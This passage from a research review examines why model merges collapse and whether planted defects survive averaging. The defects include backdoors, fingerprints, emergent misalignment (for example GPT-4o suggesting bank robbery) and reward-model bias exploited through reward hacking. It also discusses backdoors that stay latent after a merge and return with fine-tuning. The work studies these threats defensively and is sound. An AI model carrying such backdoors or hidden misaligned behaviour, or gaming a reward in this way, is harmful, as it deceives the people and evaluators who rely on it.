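Lee and colleagues compared several statistics by measuring how often a randomly chosen destructive merge has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless statistic would score 50%. The variance score gets 98%, and the same score calculated from the total power gets 100%. The share of variance due to cancellation gets 25%, and a measure of how poorly the constituents' changes agree, which closely follows sign conflict, gets 8%. Both are below 50% because the destructive merges usually had less conflict than the harmless ones.

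### Disagreement or distance from the base

If total power sorts all 22 merges correctly and variance does not, perhaps the merges failed because the merged models had moved too far from the base, rather than because of disagreement. Lee and colleagues chose variance partly because their repair method requires it, not because it predicted best.

Every destructive merge had a total-power score at least 21.2 times that of any harmless one. Since total power is never smaller than variance, the destructive merge of the two code models must have had a total-power score of at least 0.0048, while its variance score was 0.00019. The square of the ratio between these scores is variance's share of the pair's total power, which was less than 0.2%. The two models had therefore changed their weights in almost exactly the same way, which makes sense because one is an instruction-tuned version of the other.

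Their merge was roughly halfway between the base and a single code model, so disagreement can hardly have ruined it. Yet it scored 39.3%, while the base scored 68.1% and the code specialist alone scored 64.8%. There may have been a loss barrier on the line between the base and a model that had trained for so long. The merge may also have failed because it received half of the code model's feed-forward changes but none of the attention changes that had developed alongside them. If the second explanation is right, some of these collapses are weak evidence about averaging whole models.

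#### Changing the size without changing the signs

A merge coefficient changes only the length of the update, so researchers can use it to vary the distance while keeping every sign conflict. Lee and colleagues tried this with the mathematics and code specialists.

| Coefficient on the average | Mean of six tests (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.011 | 68.1 |
| 0.3 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.7 | 35.1 |
| 1.0, the full average | 28.8 |

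In their control, shown in the first row, they multiplied every entry of the average by the same number, which reduced its length to 2.2% of the original, and then applied the usual coefficient of one half. The collapse disappeared even though the two specialists still changed 42% of the weights in opposite directions. That rate is unremarkable, because the random-number formula predicts 42% for the specialists' cosine of 0.26.

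This result shows that a given rate of sign conflict is not enough on its own to break a merge. Disagreement could still be a cause, because shrinking the average also shrinks any noise the disagreement left in it, and the warning score falls in proportion. The control is also so close to the base model that it was very unlikely to fail, and it presumably has very little of either specialist's skill.

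The merge of three specialists in the earlier table also suggests that opposite signs did not cause the collapse. Adding an instruction-following model to the mathematics and code pair increased the share of cancellation from 29% to 44%, yet the collapse disappeared. The likely reason is the rule that shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest. If the instruction-following model had moved much less from the base than the other two, adding it would have shrunk their changes to the size of its own.

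Moving far from the base need not harm a model by itself, since the code specialist had moved twice as far as the merge and worked well. A large change can be safe because all its parts work together, and a merge that keeps only some of those parts can make it harmful.

Khan and colleagues found a similar effect of size when they merged four specialists. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the merge kept and how much general accuracy changed.

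| Merge of four specialists | Improvement kept (%) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, each vector at 0.25 | 52 | +1.7 |
| Each vector at 0.5 | 75 | +1.1 |
| Each vector at full strength | 42 | −9.0 |
| TIES, usual setting | 64 | +1.5 |
| TIES, best setting | 76 | +1.1 |

TIES beat the plain average, but adding the vectors at half strength, which resolves no conflicts, did about as well as the best version of TIES. Khan and colleagues chose that version using the test questions, which slightly favours TIES. Merges can also fail when the constituents agree. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) lists over-amplification as a separate type of failure, in which adding two adapters that make nearly the same change doubles that change and often damages general instruction following.

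### PRISM, a repair based on disagreement

Lee and colleagues also propose a repair called PRISM. Unlike TIES, it averages the task vectors first and then removes what looks like noise from the average. In each layer it takes the square root of the mean variance, σ, and sets a threshold of

σ × √(2 ln n)

where n is the number of merged weights in the layer. For 100 million weights, the threshold is about six times σ. PRISM sets every entry of the average below the threshold to zero and moves the others towards zero by the same amount, so a threshold of 0.3 would turn 0.5 into 0.2. So few entries pass that a second rule lowers the threshold until about 0.1% survive in each weight matrix.

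For the mathematics and code merge, PRISM brought the mean score back to 67.8%. The control with an equally short update scored 68.1%, so most of the recovery on these tests came from shrinking the update. PRISM did better on one set of programming problems, solving 65.9% compared with 62.2% for the control and 62.8% for the base. But with different prompts on the same problems, it solved 51.2% and the base 56.7%. On a hard mathematics test it scored 30.2%, well below the mathematics specialist's 53.6% and below the base's 38.2%. PRISM prevents the collapse but preserves little of what the specialists had learned, and keeping the base model would have avoided the collapse just as well.

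To protect one-sided changes, PRISM also returns the plain average when cancellation makes up less than 10% of the variance. Both of the destructive merges that the score missed fell under this rule, so PRISM left them at 37.0% and 39.3%.

### Interference inside the network

Opposite signs are only one thing that researchers mean by interference. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, examined another, which concerns the network's hidden states instead of its weights. For two task vectors A and B, it is

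cross-term = state with both − state with A alone − state with B alone + state of the base

The cross-term is zero if the effects of the two vectors add together, so it tests whether collapse comes from unexpected interactions between them. It doesn't measure sign conflict, because two opposite changes can cancel perfectly and still have a cross-term of zero.

Zhu trained LoRA adapters for six tasks on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, repeating the training with three seeds. The code adapter alone scored about 0.91 on code prompts, but adding all six task vectors with a coefficient of 1.5 reduced the score to 0.42 on average. The merged model was still broken after Zhu subtracted the cross-term, which represents the interactions between the task vectors. Subtracting it from the hidden state near the output at the end of the prompt did not change the code score in any of the three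 runs. Subtracting it at every word of the prompt and answer helped in one run and hurt in the other two.

Reducing the coefficient from 2 to 1 cut the average loss on code tests from 30.2% to 10.5% on a 7-billion-weight model with three adapters. Zhu concludes that the damage comes from each task vector separately pushing the network's states too far. Removing only a quarter of the cross-term at every word raised the code score in all three runs, which doesn't fully fit this explanation, though it also made the model worse at predicting the specialists' answers.

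Zhu also compared merging methods in the collapsed six-task merge.

| Method | Code score | Relative size of the interaction in the output | Distance of hidden states from the specialists' |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The best merge had the highest measured interaction. This reversed ranking arose mostly because Zhu used a different point of comparison for each method. With a shared point of comparison, the four methods differed by less than 2%, too little to rank them usefully. The distance between hidden states ranked them correctly, which agrees with what Cao and colleagues found for pairs of specialists.

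TIES did better here than trimming alone, but resolving sign conflicts may not be the reason. TIES also averages the surviving changes, while the trimming-only merge adds them, so its update is smaller.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The best argument that sign conflicts cause merges to fail comes from a comparison of two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, while in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and learns from a reward for good ones. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, used each method to train specialist models from Llama 3.1 8B in five subjects, then merged the specialists in pairs. The models trained by reinforcement learning had fewer sign conflicts, especially among their largest changes, and lost less performance when merged.

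| Merging method | Mean loss, supervised (%) | Mean loss, reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22 | 17 |
| Task arithmetic | 18 | 8.3 |
| TIES | 19 | 7.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 19 | 7.1 |

Here too, the size of the changes varies along with how much their signs conflict. In the three subjects where Ren and colleagues report lengths, the supervised task vectors were 8 to 11 times as long as the reinforcement-learning ones. Merging two small changes can do less damage, whatever their signs.

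Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out by moving a specialist's weights the same distance in two directions, one towards the merged model and one random. The random step did little harm to either kind of model, while the step towards the merge clearly hurt the supervised one, so direction matters. But a step towards a plain average also undoes half of the specialist's fine-tuning, which a random step does not. The supervised model could have lost its skill through this dilution alone, without any conflict.

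The two groups also had different starting points. Before reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following so that it could earn meaningful rewards. The reinforcement-learning specialists therefore probably shared some skill in those three subjects, which averaging would preserve. With plain averaging, they had a large advantage over the supervised models in mathematics and instruction following. Their advantage was smaller or absent in the two subjects that the earlier fine-tuning didn't cover. On logic puzzles they lost 56% and the supervised models lost 65%, while on ranking documents both groups lost 2.3%.

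Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *Sparsity Curse*. They merged public models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning usually merged worse than supervised ones. In two of them, a mathematics model and a code model, training had moved only 1.92% of all weights in opposite directions, and about nine in ten of the weights changed in both had moved the same way. Yet merging the two by plain averaging lowered the score on a programming test from the code model's 36.58% to 15.24%, and merging them with TIES gave only 16.46%.

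This is hard to explain by sign conflict. It is also hard to explain by the size of the changes alone, because reinforcement learning usually makes small ones. Some of the scores look unreliable. The code model got 4.76% on easy mathematics problems and 57.32% on harder ones, which suggests that the test often failed to detect its answers.

Wu and colleagues also provide some evidence that conflicts matter. At each conflicting weight, their merging method keeps the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. For a pair of 7-billion-weight mathematics models, the merged model scored 70.78% on the harder problems with this rule and 63.52% without it. A few conflicts at important weights may do much more harm than many conflicts elsewhere, which a count of conflicting signs would not show.

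### An experiment that would separate the two causes

The size of the weight changes and the disagreement between their signs are hard to separate because both grow with training. Lee and colleagues trained the Japanese and biomedical specialists on one billion words or word fragments each, and the pair merged harmlessly. After about another billion each at five times the learning rate, both specialists had improved in their own fields, but the merged model's performance had collapsed. By then the specialists' changes disagreed more, but both models had probably also moved further from the base.

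A plain average depends only on the mean of the models' changes to each weight. The pairs of changes (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (2, −1) have variances of 0, 0.25 and 2.25, but all three average to 0.5 and so give the same merged weight. Disagreement can therefore affect a plain average only through the direction and length of the mean change. A better test would check whether averaging models that disagree produces a worse direction.

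To find out, researchers could prepare three kinds of update from one base:

- the task vector of a single specialist
- the average of two repeat runs on one task
- the average of two specialists in different tasks

They would then rescale the updates to the same length in every layer, test them over a range of lengths, and include the attention layers. If all three performed worse than the base model from about the same length, distance from the base would be the main cause. If the average of two different specialists failed at a much shorter length, disagreement between their updates would also be causing damage. They would also need to test the specialists' own skills, since cancellation can erase those without making the merged model worse than the base.

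Updates of equal length can have unequal effects, as the interference functional implies. Researchers could repeat the test with updates matched by how much they change the base model's outputs on ordinary text. This matching would also make the comparison between supervised and reinforcement-learning specialists fairer, if both started from the same model. The answer may still depend on how the models are merged. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) examines 28 properties of pairs of image models and finds that the properties that predict a good merge differ between merging methods. It also finds that the similarity of the models' gradients is the most consistent predictor.

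## Whether a defect found in only one model disappears

Averaging only dilutes a weight change found in one model, so a defect caused by that change might be expected to shrink gradually as more models are added. Researchers have tested this by planting a known defect in one model and measuring it again after averaging. In the two best-known tests, from 2023 and 2024, which mostly used small models, the planted defects usually faded faster than the weight changes behind them. Later tests on larger models often had the same result, but some planted behaviours hardly faded at all.

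### Shortcuts and social bias

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned BERT models to judge whether film reviews are positive, and taught each model a different shortcut. They inserted new, meaningless symbols into some of the reviews and set the labels by a rule, such as which of two symbols came first. They trained each model until it followed its rule more than 95% of the time.

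They then tested weighted averages of pairs of these models. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high at every weighting, but neither shortcut worked when the weights were nearly equal. An average of six models, each with its own shortcut, followed each shortcut about as often as random guessing would. It was also more accurate on ordinary reviews than the individual models, and the difference was statistically significant. A single model trained on all the data together kept most of the shortcuts.

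As a control, Zaman and colleagues trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had another that the other model lacked. The shared shortcut survived averaging, slightly weakened, while the two unshared ones faded. So averaging did not simply erase everything the models had learned about the strange symbols.

To explain the difference, they estimated which weights each model relied on and how much two models' weights overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was about 0.8 for the ordinary task and 0.7 for two different shortcuts. This supports their idea that shared skills depend on the same weights, but the gap is small and comes from only two pairs of models.

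Social bias faded less completely. Zaman and colleagues trained one classifier on tweets in which the author's age was linked to the label, and another on tweets in which the author's gender was. They measured bias by how differently each model labelled the two groups. Merging reduced the age gap from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender gap from 0.122 to 0.047, and lowered accuracy by about half a point. But these figures come from two merges with different weightings, each chosen for low bias, so they don't show what a plain average would do to both biases at once. Training one model on the combined data gave gaps of 0.099 for age and 0.033 for gender, and better accuracy, because mixing the data weakened both links.

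### Backdoors in text classifiers

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, ran a similar test with backdoors. They fine-tuned BERT on five poisoned versions of the same film reviews, each with a different kind of trigger, and measured how often a triggered review received the attacker's label. They averaged each backdoored model with one clean model, then averaged all five backdoored models together, first without the clean model and then with it.

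| Trigger | Backdoored model alone (%) | With one clean model (%) | Five backdoored models (%) | All six models (%) | Clean model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| A fixed sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
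| Words associated with one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Mean | 95.0 | 51.3 | 25.5 | 23.1 | 18.4 |

The clean model has no backdoor, but it still mistakenly gives the attacker's label 18.4% of the time on average, partly because some triggers change the wording of the review. That rate is a more realistic target than zero, and the six-model average came within five points of it. Averaging did not reduce accuracy on ordinary reviews. The average of the five backdoored models did almost as well as the average of all six, because each backdoored model had no backdoor for the other four triggers.

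Mean success fell much less on OLID, a set of posts labelled as offensive or not, from 96.8% to 50.5%. A clean model scored 42.4%, so the backdoors accounted for only about 8 points of what remained. The gap between the averaged model and a clean one was largest on QNLI, where the averaged model scored 26.5% and the clean model 15.4%. On news topics the two scores were 2.8% and 2.1%.

The choice of partner also mattered. Arora and colleagues averaged the model that responded to rare words with one clean model trained on a different set of reviews. The backdoor still succeeded 78.0% of the time with a partner trained on Amazon reviews, 84.8% with one trained on Yelp and 99.5% with one trained on IMDB. With all three partners, success fell to 13.1%. In another test, a backdoor still succeeded 67.3% of the time when its model had trained three times as long as the clean partner.

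#### Other merging methods

On the film reviews, backdoors still succeeded 22.8% of the time on average after six models were merged with TIES, about the same as after plain averaging. The figure was 23.5% for Fisher merging, which gives more influence to the weights that matter most in each model. TIES can preserve a backdoor by keeping an unshared change at full size, but these six models had all trained on the same task, so the other five had probably changed many of the weights that the backdoor used. In that case TIES would average the backdoor's changes with theirs, or discard them where larger combined changes went in the opposite direction. When the other models were trained on different datasets, TIES removed less of the backdoor than averaging did.

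### Why a smaller change can leave no visible defect

A classifier reports only the label with the highest score, so a change in its scores affects the output only when a different label comes out on top. Suppose the words of a review put the correct label 2 points ahead, and a trigger adds 5 points to the wrong label. The wrong label now leads by 3 points, so the backdoored model gives the wrong answer.

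Now average K models trained on the same task, only one of which has the backdoor, and suppose that scores change in proportion to the weights. All K models know the task, so the correct label keeps its lead of 2 points, but the trigger adds only 5/K. The backdoor works if

5/K > 2

When two models are averaged, the trigger adds 2.5 points, which is still enough to change the predicted label. With three, it adds only 1.67 points and the label stays correct, although a third of the weight change remains. The correct label has a larger lead on clearer reviews, so the backdoor stops working on those first as more models are averaged.

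*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, under plain averaging, a backdoor in one language model succeeded 91.7% of the time with two models, 87.5% with three, 16.7% with four, 4.2% with five and never with six. The largest drop came between three and four models, although the backdoored model's share of the average fell only from a third to a quarter. These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of only about 24 prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

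In *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect in CLIP image models without changing the number of models. They subtracted a clean model's weights from a backdoored model's weights, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the clean model. Raising the coefficient sharply increased attack success, while accuracy on normal images stayed about the same.

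#### Defects without a threshold

If thresholds explain the sudden disappearance, a defect measured on a continuous scale should fade gradually. Memorised text provides a test. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, including 1,000 that all the copies shared. They then took the ratio of the probabilities that the original GPT-2 and the fine-tuned models assigned to those articles. A ratio of 1 means that fine-tuning added no memorisation of an article, and a lower ratio means more memorisation.

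| Models averaged | Articles that one model saw | Articles that all models saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 0.240 |

Averaging two, three and four models left a half, a third and a quarter of each model's weight change. Memorisation of a model's own articles fell slightly further, to about 47%, 28% and 18% of the single model's level on a logarithmic scale. There was no sudden drop, and a trace of the articles was still measurable in the average of four models.

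Arora and colleagues also measured both kinds of defect in one language model. The backdoored model produced the attacker's text for 98.5% of triggered prompts, and averaging it with one clean model cut this to 2.0%. The backdoored model also did worse than the clean one on four tests of general ability, but between a third and a half of that damage remained after averaging, roughly in proportion to the backdoored model's weight in the average.

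A threshold may not be the only reason a defect disappears. Ramé and colleagues' argument about rare features implies that averaging should shrink a defect built from scratch across several layers faster than it shrinks the weights that produce the defect.

### Backdoors in merges of specialists

In the film-review example, the merged model gives the correct label because all the models support it. In a merge of specialists, only one model has learned the task, so averaging weakens its correct answers along with its backdoor.

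Suppose the base model gives the correct label a lead of 0.4 points, and fine-tuning adds 1.6, for the same total of 2. In an average of K specialists, the lead is 0.4 + 1.6/K, while the trigger still adds 5/K. The backdoor then works in merges of up to eight models, compared with two when all the models have been trained on the task. If the base model gave the correct label no lead, the backdoor would work in a merge of any size, because averaging would shrink the lead and the trigger's effect by the same factor.

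Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, found that backdoors can survive merging with clean models. They combined six CLIP specialists, two of which had backdoors. On the tasks of those two specialists, mean attack success was 99.2% before merging, 93.1% after plain averaging and 99.4% after TIES. For clean specialists in the same two tasks, it was 33.2%.

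Adding a clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks lowered mean attack success from 53.8% to 29.5%, compared with 24.8% for individual clean specialists. The 53.8% and 24.8% are averages over all six tasks, and the 29.5% appears to be as well. Accuracy also rose from 71.5% to 83.8%, which is a surprisingly large gain from two more models, so the merges may have differed in other ways too.

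Yang and colleagues also report that backdoors spread to tasks whose specialists were clean. On pictures of house numbers, attack success was 36.2% for the clean specialist and 73.2% for the merged model. But merging also reduced accuracy on ordinary house numbers from 96.3% to 66.0%, so mistakes unrelated to the backdoor could account for part of the increase. Merging six clean specialists would show how much of the increase comes from such mistakes.

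#### Weaknesses inherited from the base

A defect that seems to belong to one model can survive averaging when all the models share part of it. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones trained on the same task. An ordinary backdoor then worked less than 0.3% of the time. Backdoors that exploited a weakness already present in the base model worked 27.3% of the time on one dataset and 84.0% on another. Every model had inherited that weakness, so adding clean models could not dilute it.

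Pawlak and colleagues tried to weaken these backdoors by training a model with a simple backdoor of their own, isolating the weight change it caused, and subtracting that change from the merged model. This reduced the two success rates to 16.6% and 65.3% without requiring knowledge of the original trigger, but the stronger backdoor still worked on most images.

### Tests on larger language models

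Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, tested merging as a defence against backdoors in language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They trained a clean LoRA adapter on a small sample of trustworthy data for the same task, added it to the base model, and merged the result with the backdoored model by SLERP. When the task was recognising emotions in tweets, merging cut the success rate of one backdoor from 74.9% to 4.7% in GPT2-XL, from 100% to 12.9% in Llama-2, and from 100% to 1.8% in a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model. On film reviews, none of five backdoors succeeded more than 9.1% of the time in any of these models after merging.

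Merging with a single clean model had much less effect in Arora and colleagues' BERT tests, where backdoor attacks still succeeded 51.3% of the time on average. The two studies used different backdoors and merging methods, so model size may not explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues also compared merging methods against a backdoor that made Llama-2 give harmful answers in conversation. The backdoor worked 38.0% of the time with no defence, 10.5% after a linear merge and 36.5% after TIES. TIES did much better against most of the other backdoors, so its effect is hard to predict.

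#### Planted fingerprints

Model developers sometimes plant harmless secret responses, called fingerprints, that help them recognise stolen copies of their models. A thief might merge a stolen model with another to remove its fingerprint, so researchers have tested whether many kinds of fingerprint survive merging in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their results show how merging affects a behaviour that only one of the models has.

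Most fingerprints fade as the other model's share grows. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), 95.1% of a Llama-3.1-8B model's 1,024 fingerprints survived when that model made up 90% of an average with the instruction-tuned version of Llama. *CTCC* (2025) also finds that a fingerprint becomes less reliable as its model's share falls. Some kinds are far more fragile. In tests in *EverTracer* (2025), one fingerprint had weakened greatly even when its model made up 70% of the merge.

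Other fingerprints survive almost any merge. *FPEdit* (2025) reports on merges of a fingerprinted LLaMA2-7B with the chat version of the same model. One fingerprint relied on tokens (words or word fragments) that rarely appear in training, and it worked 100% of the time at every ratio tested. The suggested reason is that the clean model barely responds to these tokens, so it does little to counteract the planted response. In the earlier example, this corresponds to a correct label whose lead is so small that even a much smaller push can overcome it.

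Rare tokens do not always protect a fingerprint from merging. *DNF* (2026) finds that a rare-token fingerprint resists merging in Mistral-7B, but *KinGuard* (2026) reports that a fingerprint of the same family quickly disappeared when LLaMA2-7B was merged with a mathematics model. In the same merges, a fingerprint taught as a body of connected knowledge stayed near 100%.

A defect that nobody planted, such as a bias or a false belief that affects many answers, may be more like connected knowledge than like a response to a secret phrase. If so, averaging could be less effective at removing natural defects than its many successes against simple backdoors suggest.

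### Erased or latent

A defect that no longer shows after averaging may still be latent, meaning a modest change to the model could bring it back. A plain average of K models still contains 1/K of the weight change behind the defect, but we can't tell from that alone how easily the behaviour would return.

Raising the merge coefficient can restore a defect that averaging diluted. Developers often raise it to recover diluted skills, and near a threshold even a small increase could bring back a backdoor that went undetected in an earlier test.

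Two studies of skills suggest that behaviours lost in merging are easy to restore. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) describes a way to recover each specialist's full performance from the sum of all the task vectors by switching off selected weight changes. It concludes that the specialists' information is "not erased but rather preserved" in the sum. *HR-Merge* (2026) reports a merge of eight image specialists that kept 93.3% of their accuracy on average. Adding back the largest 10% of what the merge had left out of a specialist could recover much of the lost accuracy on that specialist's task.

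Both methods use the original specialist to decide what to switch off or add back, so part of the recovered information comes from outside the merged model. They show that a small edit can restore the specialist's behaviour when the specialist is still available, but not that the behaviour would return without it.

Further training is the more worrying possibility, because people often fine-tune merged models. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a backdoor's underlying features can survive a defence even when the attack success rate is very low, and that further tuning can reactivate them. *ForgetMark* (2026) gives a related example, a fingerprint made of answers that a model has learned to suppress. The suppression survived merging, but fine-tuning on ordinary conversations gradually brought the answers back.

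Neither result concerns a defect that averaging had hidden. Zaman et al. and Arora et al. tested their merged models without training them further. Researchers could make one merge that includes a backdoored model and another from only clean models, then fine-tune both on the same unrelated data. If the backdoor returned only in the first merge, averaging would have hidden it without removing it.

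Editing the weights to remove what remains of the defect is also difficult. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) explains that the weights behind a backdoor are hard to separate from those the model needs for ordinary work. Developers can at least look for what remains by measuring the probability of an unwanted answer, as Zaman and colleagues did with the news articles, instead of checking only whether the model gives that answer.

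## Whether misaligned behaviour survives a merge

Researchers who plant a backdoor choose which model gets it, so they know whether the other models in the merge share it. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, arises without anyone choosing which model gets it. Two developers can cause it separately, using data on different subjects. If their models end up with the same defect, averaging them will not dilute it.

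### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, got the same result with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. Because a reward is a single number and carries little information about how to misbehave, Wang and colleagues suspect the model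 already represents such behaviour before fine-tuning.

They then looked for a common cause with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features. It found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. One of them, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models.

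This is awkward for the view that averaging cancels errors, because models trained on separate data may not have independent errors.

### When different data produce the same defect

How much two misaligned models have in common seems to depend on the form of their training data. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from the internal activity of each of several misaligned models, and most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of data.

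| Base model | Training data of the two models | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
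| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; the aesthetic tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to give dangerous medical advice changed it in much the same direction as fine-tuning one to express a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos, as long as both were trained on ordinary conversation. The similarity disappeared when they rewrote the musical tastes as computer functions.

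The directions were also not interchangeable. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction from its activations cut that rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

These results need not contradict the discovery of a single toxic persona feature, because two models could share that feature even if most of their other changes differ and their directions are orthogonal overall. The two groups still disagree about the explanation. Li and colleagues argue that a misaligned model has not simply switched to an evil character. The misaligned models gave their worst answers to questions that the base model represented as similar to the training data. Models only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

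The two accounts lead to different expectations about merging an untested pair of models. If misalignment is a single character, any two misaligned models share it. If it depends on the training data, two models trained on bad advice probably share most of the defect, while one trained on advice and one trained on code may share little. The only direct test merged two advice models, for which both accounts predict the same result, so it doesn't show which account is right.

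### Merging two misaligned models

That test is in Zhou and Rodolà (2026), *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They took publicly released LoRA adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each base, they merged the two adapters with each other, and also merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task:

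merged change = (1 − λ) × misaligned adapter + λ × partner

They rescaled the benign partner so that it changed each part of the network as much as the misaligned adapter did. The partner's share of the merge, λ, therefore measures how much the merge dilutes the misaligned adapter.

The merged models answered eight general questions, such as what they would wish for, and a language model judged the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that the judge found misaligned. The table shows each merged model's rate as a percentage of the weighted mean of its two constituents' rates if the partner was misaligned, or of the original adapter's rate if the partner was benign.

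| Partner's share (%) | Qwen, misaligned partner (%) | Qwen, benign partner (%) | Llama, misaligned partner (%) | Llama, benign partner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 20 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 30 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 40 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 50 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |

An equal merge keeps half of the original adapter, whether its partner is benign or misaligned. With a benign partner, the merged model shows almost no broad misalignment, because half of the adapter is too little to produce it. With a misaligned partner, 95% of the broad misalignment remains in Qwen and 92% in Llama, because the second adapter supplies the missing half of the effect. This can happen even if the two adapters changed different weights. If each half has about half the effect on the network's internal activity, and the effects point in the same direction, the total is close to the original.

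The benign columns also resemble the results for backdoors, with the defect disappearing much faster than the weight change behind it.

### Reward models that share a bias

A shared defect can even become more consistent after averaging, as *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found when it tested WARM on a preference that all the reward models had learned. WARM averages reward models to counter reward hacking, and Ramé and colleagues, who proposed it, expected it to fail in such a case.

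Researchers trained a language model to give two kinds of answer to certain prompts: good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI", and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred the better answers but did not favour the keyword itself. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Every reward model trained on these pairs could therefore learn the same false rule, that mentioning "AI" makes an answer better.

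Hahm and colleagues measured the bias by having the reward models score 1,000 pairs of answers that were similar except for the keyword. A single reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the averaged model did so in 96.8%.

The scores suggest why the averaged model did worse.

| | Single reward model | WARM average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score with "AI" | 5.84 | 3.44 |
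| Mean score without "AI" | 5.23 | 2.80 |
| Difference | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation of all scores | 1.68 | 0.97 |

The bias stayed the same size while the scores became less spread out. In the single model, random errors sometimes outweighed the bias, so the model chose the answer without the keyword. Averaging reduces those errors, so the bias determines the choice in more pairs. If the score differences are normally distributed, a rise from 76.9% to 96.8% requires errors about 2.5 times smaller relative to the bias. Averaging six models with independent errors would give roughly that reduction. The standard deviations also include real differences between answers, so they illustrate this mechanism but don't prove it.

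Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%, both with the single reward model and with WARM. Two other methods designed to resist reward hacking held the share to 59% and 67%, but they improved the quality of the answers much less.

Averaging did not cause all of that rise. Hahm and colleagues also used four outside reward models that scored answers without the keyword higher in matched pairs. When these models selected the best of several answers from the biased language model, the keyword still became more common, because the answers containing it were better. The matched pairs are therefore the cleaner evidence about averaging.

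### Broad misalignment fades before narrow harm

When only one of the models being merged is misaligned, dilution reduces the harm, but the most visible part disappears first. Zhou and Rodolà also measured the narrow behaviour the adapters had learned directly, which was bad medical or financial advice. To do this, they set versions of the eight general questions in a hospital or a financial firm. For example, they rewrote a question about making a quick buck so that it came from a financial adviser.

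When the benign adapter made up 40% of the merge, the Qwen medical model's broad misalignment fell to 10% of its original rate, and its narrow harm fell to 37% of its original rate. Across four misaligned adapters and seven mixing shares, narrow harm survived significantly better than broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Most of the other six involved either very little dilution or so much that both behaviours had almost disappeared.

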